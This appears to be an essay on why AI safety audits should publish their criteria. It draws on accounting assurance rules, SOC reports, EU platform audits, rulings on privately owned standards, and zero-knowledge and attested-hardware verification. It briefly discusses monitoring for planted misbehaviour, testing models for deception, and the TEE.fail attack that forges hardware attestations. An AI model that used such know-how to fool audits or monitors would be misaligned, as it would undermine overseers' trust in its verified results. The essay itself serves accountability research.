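An example from the PCAOB rules shows why readers need to see the criteria. Two companies each hire an auditor to confirm that their customers are satisfied. One measures satisfaction by whether it has resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and the other by repeat purchases over three months. Both criteria can be suitable, and both companies might pass, but a customer with a broken washing machine would care very much which one the auditor used. The company or whoever hires the auditor normally selects the criteria, so readers need to see what was selected to protect themselves.

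### A questionnaire that outsiders could not get

American accountants have checked companies against something very close to a restricted standard. A group of defence contractors committed to six principles of business ethics. Each company filled in a yearly questionnaire about its policies and could ask an accountant to check its answers. The criteria were in the questionnaire and its instructions, which were not generally available.

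Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 9101*, the accountant should normally restrict the report to the company and other named parties, such as the industry group. If the company wants a report that anyone can use, it only has to attach the questionnaire.

In one of the model reports, a company answered yes to Question 12, about telling employees what happened after they reported a breach of its code. In practice, the company mostly handed out newspaper articles and press releases about violations it had reported to the government. An employee whose complaint never reached the government would have learned nothing about its outcome from these. The accountant therefore rejects the answer to Question 12 and accepts the other positive answers.

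A reader who had only the words "except for Question 12" could not tell whether the exception concerned a serious failure or a missing form. Without seeing the questions, the reader also could not tell what the company had said yes to in the answers the accountant accepted.

Even with the questionnaire attached, the report covers less than people might assume. The accountant checks that the company had certain policies and programmes in operation. The report has to state that the accountant did not check whether these worked well enough to make employees obey the code, or whether the company complied with the law on government contracts. An AI auditor could easily create the same misunderstanding by confirming that a developer has a system for monitoring its models. Readers might think the system catches misbehaviour, unless they could see that the standard only required a system to exist.

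### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

An audit can use public criteria even when its evidence is confidential. Companies that store or process other firms' data often hire accountants for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) examination. The criteria are in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), which anyone can read. A committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the criteria and put them out for public comment.

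A type 2 SOC 2 report, the fuller kind, contains the auditor's opinion, a detailed description of the tests, and the results. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists its permitted users as the company itself and parties who know enough about the company's system, such as customers, business partners and regulators. A reader without that knowledge could misjudge how serious a failed test was.

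A SOC 3 report includes the auditor's opinion but omits the detailed tests and results. As Withum's *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance* explains, the company can distribute it freely, but the auditor must first do the work that a SOC 2 report requires.

| | SOC 2, type 2 | SOC 3 | AI audit under a restricted standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can read the criteria | Anyone | Anyone | The developer and the auditor |
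| Who receives the opinion | Named readers | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who receives the detailed tests and results | Named readers | Nobody, in this report | The developer and the auditor |

SOC 3 reports are short and leave out the evidence, but their readers can look up what the auditor was checking. A developer could cite these reports to defend announcing only that it passed an audit, but the comparison is weak when outsiders cannot read the standard.

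The SOC criteria also show that public criteria can be too loose for readers to learn much from them. Under many of them, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are good enough "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination those objectives come largely from the company's own promises to customers. The AICPA criteria for availability set no minimum level of performance. A company that promises to keep its service running 99 per cent of the time can be offline for more than three and a half days a year, and one that promises 99.99 per cent for about 53 minutes, yet both could receive a favourable opinion. Readers would have the same problem if an AI auditor published the headings of its standard but not the pass marks.

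Public criteria don't guarantee that the auditor did the work, either. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* (SOC) services page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor in the SOC market, and that it will act against members found not to have followed professional standards.

### Announcing a pass

Suppose an AI developer puts a badge on its website that reads "Independently audited for safety", but the audit used a restricted standard. The badge's intended users are the public, who cannot read the criteria.

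An auditor that followed ISAE 3000 could not issue a public report while the criteria remained private. It could persuade the developer to publish them, or it could write a restricted-use report for readers who have them, such as the developer's board. The board would still learn something useful from that report.

A developer might try to get around this by accepting a restricted report and then advertising the result. The international rules partly address this problem. Before taking on the work, an auditor should consider whether the report is likely to spread beyond its intended users, who selected the criteria, and whether the client wants to use the auditor's name inappropriately. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, an auditor also doesn't report through a symbol, such as a badge, unless a written report is readily available alongside it, for example through a link.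 That report must identify the criteria and summarise what the auditor did.

The written report would also show how sure the auditor was. ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. After thorough work, an auditor can give reasonable assurance and state that the company complied, but after more limited work it can report only that nothing came to its attention to suggest otherwise. A badge could show "passed" in both cases, though the second statement is much weaker.

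An audit badge can also become outdated when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. If a developer changed a chatbot's safety filters in March, an audit from February might no longer apply. But readers can't tell which changes matter if they don't know what the auditor required.

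Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research are not accounting firms and have to follow ISAE 3000 only if they claim to. They often give readers more than a SOC 3 report would, since they publish their questions and much of their reasoning. The rule would matter more for the auditors that companies have promised to hire under the White House accord. The companies could choose auditors that follow ISAE 3000, though the published commitments don't require it. Non-accountants can also follow ISAE 3000 if they meet ethics and quality requirements as demanding as those for accountants.

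### Audits of online platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to pay an independent organisation to check each year whether they comply with the Act. The first reports came out in late 2024.

The basic criteria are public because they are the law, but the law often uses words that an auditor can't measure directly. For example, platforms must deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner, and the Act doesn't say how many hours that allows, so someone has to choose a number. The European Commission's detailed rules for these audits, adopted in 2023, require a platform to give its auditor any benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor doesn't have to accept them, but a platform that considers a week timely can at least make that the starting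 point.

If one platform passes with a 24-hour benchmark and another with a seven-day benchmark, the results mean quite different things. A researcher can point this out only if both numbers appear in the published reports. Platforms must publish the reports within three months of receiving them, but they may remove confidential information and details that could create security weaknesses. They must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, with their reasons for each removal.

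When a platform audit's benchmark is redacted, the public cannot see part of the standard, but the regulator can still read everything. This is a large improvement on a private arrangement between an AI developer and its auditor, because a regulator that finds a benchmark too generous can open its own investigation.

The system does not remove the pressure on auditors to be lenient. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), while the Act was still a proposal, that a few very large clients could capture the firms that audit them. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits the other services an auditor can sell to the platform, but an auditor still has reason to want the platform to hire it again next year.

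### Standards that somebody owns

In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled on whether the public can demand to see a privately owned standard. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four technical standards, most of them on toy safety. A private body called CEN had written the standards, and its members sold copies. The Commission refused, arguing that free access would harm CEN's commercial interests, and a lower court agreed.

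In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. The standards were "harmonised", meaning the Commission had requested them and a manufacturer who followed them could presume its product met the legal requirements. The Court reasoned that this effect made them part of EU law. People must be able to find out what the law requires and check whether a product complies, so the public interest in disclosure outweighed CEN's commercial interests. The Court did not abolish copyright in standards, which was a separate question.

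In a related ruling in 2023, an American appeals court held that fair use allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards online for free after governments had written them into law by reference.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems can also be presumed to comply if they follow harmonised standards. The Court's reasoning in the European ruling should apply to these AI standards as much as to the ones for toys.

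A voluntary audit doesn't give anyone a right to see the private auditor's criteria, because it doesn't determine what the company can legally do. The case for disclosure would become much stronger if a government relied on the result. If a law let a company release a model only after passing an audit, or protected it from lawsuits because it had passed, the auditor's pass mark would help to determine what the company could legally do. It would then be hard to justify hiding the pass mark from the people the law was meant to protect.

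A standard behind a paywall is a much smaller problem than one that outsiders can't obtain at any price. The International Organization for Standardization sells ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI, for roughly two hundred Swiss francs. The price keeps out many students and curious users, and selling access is a poor way to distribute something that affects the public. But an insurer, a newspaper or a university can buy a copy, find a weakness and tell everyone else. Nobody can do this under a restricted standard. ISAE 3000 allows criteria to come from an organisation that sells them, and doesn't obviously require free access. However, a licence that stopped buyers from discussing what they had read would defeat the purpose of making the criteria available.

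### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography can give outsiders much stronger evidence that a reported score is correct. In a zero-knowledge proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues applied this to AI in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their method works roughly like this:

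1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, such as a hash, which commits it to that model.
2. It runs the model on a public set of test questions.
3. It produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave these answers and that they add up to the reported score.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's internal numbers, called weights.

A customer normally has to trust the developer to report the real score and to say truthfully which model was tested. With a proof, the developer can't invent a score or attribute one model's result to another. South and colleagues also suggest that customers could later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the tested model.

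Proofs take far more computation than running the model, so early demonstrations used small models. Later work has reduced the computation needed. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters could be proved in less than 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proofs for 300 prompts would take a single machine about three days. That would be practical for a yearly audit, but leading models are many times larger, and long answers would take more computation to prove.

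In the 300-prompt test, somebody also has to decide which answers are refusals. If another AI model grades the answers, the proof has to cover that model too. If people grade them, the proof can show what the chatbot answered, but not that the graders judged the answers fairly.

### Running the audit on attested hardware

A cheaper method uses special processors that can run a program in a protected area, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran.

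Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe how to use this for AI in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The developer sends its encrypted model into the protected area, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. The program runs the test and releases the score with an attestation, without revealing the prompts to the developer or the weights to the auditor. An outsider can check that the agreed program produced the score, and a user can check that they are talking to the model that was tested. The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

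Running a model in a processor's protected mode can be much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof, because the model runs in the ordinary way. In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processor slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, so the extra time for 300 prompts would be trivial.

The weakness is that everyone has to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They placed less than $1,000 of equipment between a computer's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, and could then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the audit takes place in its own data centre. It would be safer to use a machine in a building that neither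 the developer nor its contractors control.

Neither technique lets outsiders tell whether a standard is weak. A developer could prove that its model met "the criterion with this fingerprint", but a reader who couldn't see the criterion would not know whether it required 297 refusals or 240. South and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the test questions are public. An auditor could still use either technique and keep its questions private if it published the pass mark and what counted as a refusal.

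### Reasons to withhold a standard

Some criteria contain dangerous information. A standard for biological or chemical risks might list the steps that a model must not explain, and that list could tell an attacker which steps are hardest. But the auditor could keep only the list private and publish the pass mark and the broader requirement, for example that the model refuse all requests for help with making nerve agents. Readers would still know roughly what the model had to do.

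Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding a standard. A developer's secrets are mostly in the evidence it gives the auditor, such as how it trains its models, and the auditor can usually word a criterion without them. "The monitoring system must catch at least 95 per cent of planted misbehaviour" reveals nothing about how the system works. If a criterion does mention a secret method, the auditor could publish the general requirement and note that it has removed a technical detail. The auditor may also worry that rivals will copy tests for deception that it spent years developing. It could still sell copies of its standard, which would at least let critics read it.

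The need to reuse expensive test items justifies keeping the prompts private, but not the criteria.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, but restricting access to a standard does little to achieve this, because the developer most likely to game it has already read it. Secrecy could only slow down developers that have not yet hired the same auditor, and each of them would see the standard once it hired that auditor.

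### Publishing part of a standard

An auditor that won't publish everything has several ways to give outsiders some of what they need.

| What the auditor does | What stays private | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes the criteria and pass marks | The test items and any dangerous details | Whether the test was demanding |
| Releases the whole standard after a delay | Everything, for a while | Whether the test was demanding, but only later |
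| Publishes a fingerprint of the standard before the audit | Everything | Nothing until the release, then that nobody changed the standard |
| Shows the standard to a regulator or second auditor | Everything, from the public | What that reader thought of it |

The first option is usually best, and the AILuminate benchmark shows that it is practical. The others are more useful for the few criteria that an auditor can't publish straight away.

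AI companies often replace their models within months, so if publication is delayed, people might learn that a pass mark was too low only after they had stopped using the model. They would still learn something about the auditor, and the prospect of this could affect its behaviour from the start. In the earlier illustration, honesty cost the auditor $2.5 million on average, and exposure for leniency would cost it $20 million. If a promise to publish after a year raised the chance of exposure from 1 per cent to 25 per cent, leniency would cost $5 million on average, making honesty cheaper.

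An auditor that promises to release its standard later might regret having set a lenient one and quietly tighten it first. If it publishes a hash of the standard before the audit begins, as it would for the prompts in a pre-registered test, outsiders can detect any change.

The auditor should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone who knew or guessed the rest of the file could find the pass mark by trying all 301 possible numbers of refusals until the hash matched. The auditor must also tie each hash to one announced audit. If it published hashes of a strict standard and a lenient one, it could use the lenient one and later reveal the strict one.

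Some criteria may be too dangerous to release even after several years, and for those the best remedy is probably a second reader, such as a regulator, another auditor or the proposed overseer of auditors. European regulators already read the passages that platforms redact. Similarly, under the PCAOB rules, when criteria suit only a limited group, its members can agree to them directly or through a designated representative. A regulator could represent the public in a similar way, although the report would remain restricted under those rules.

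The second reader should publish more than its approval. It could state whether the standard has become easier to meet, whether it differs between clients, and whether it leaves out any well-known hazard, without helping anyone make a weapon.

Outsiders would then depend on the second reader's competence and independence. If the developer chose and paid for the second opinion, it could look for a favorable one, as it could with the first.
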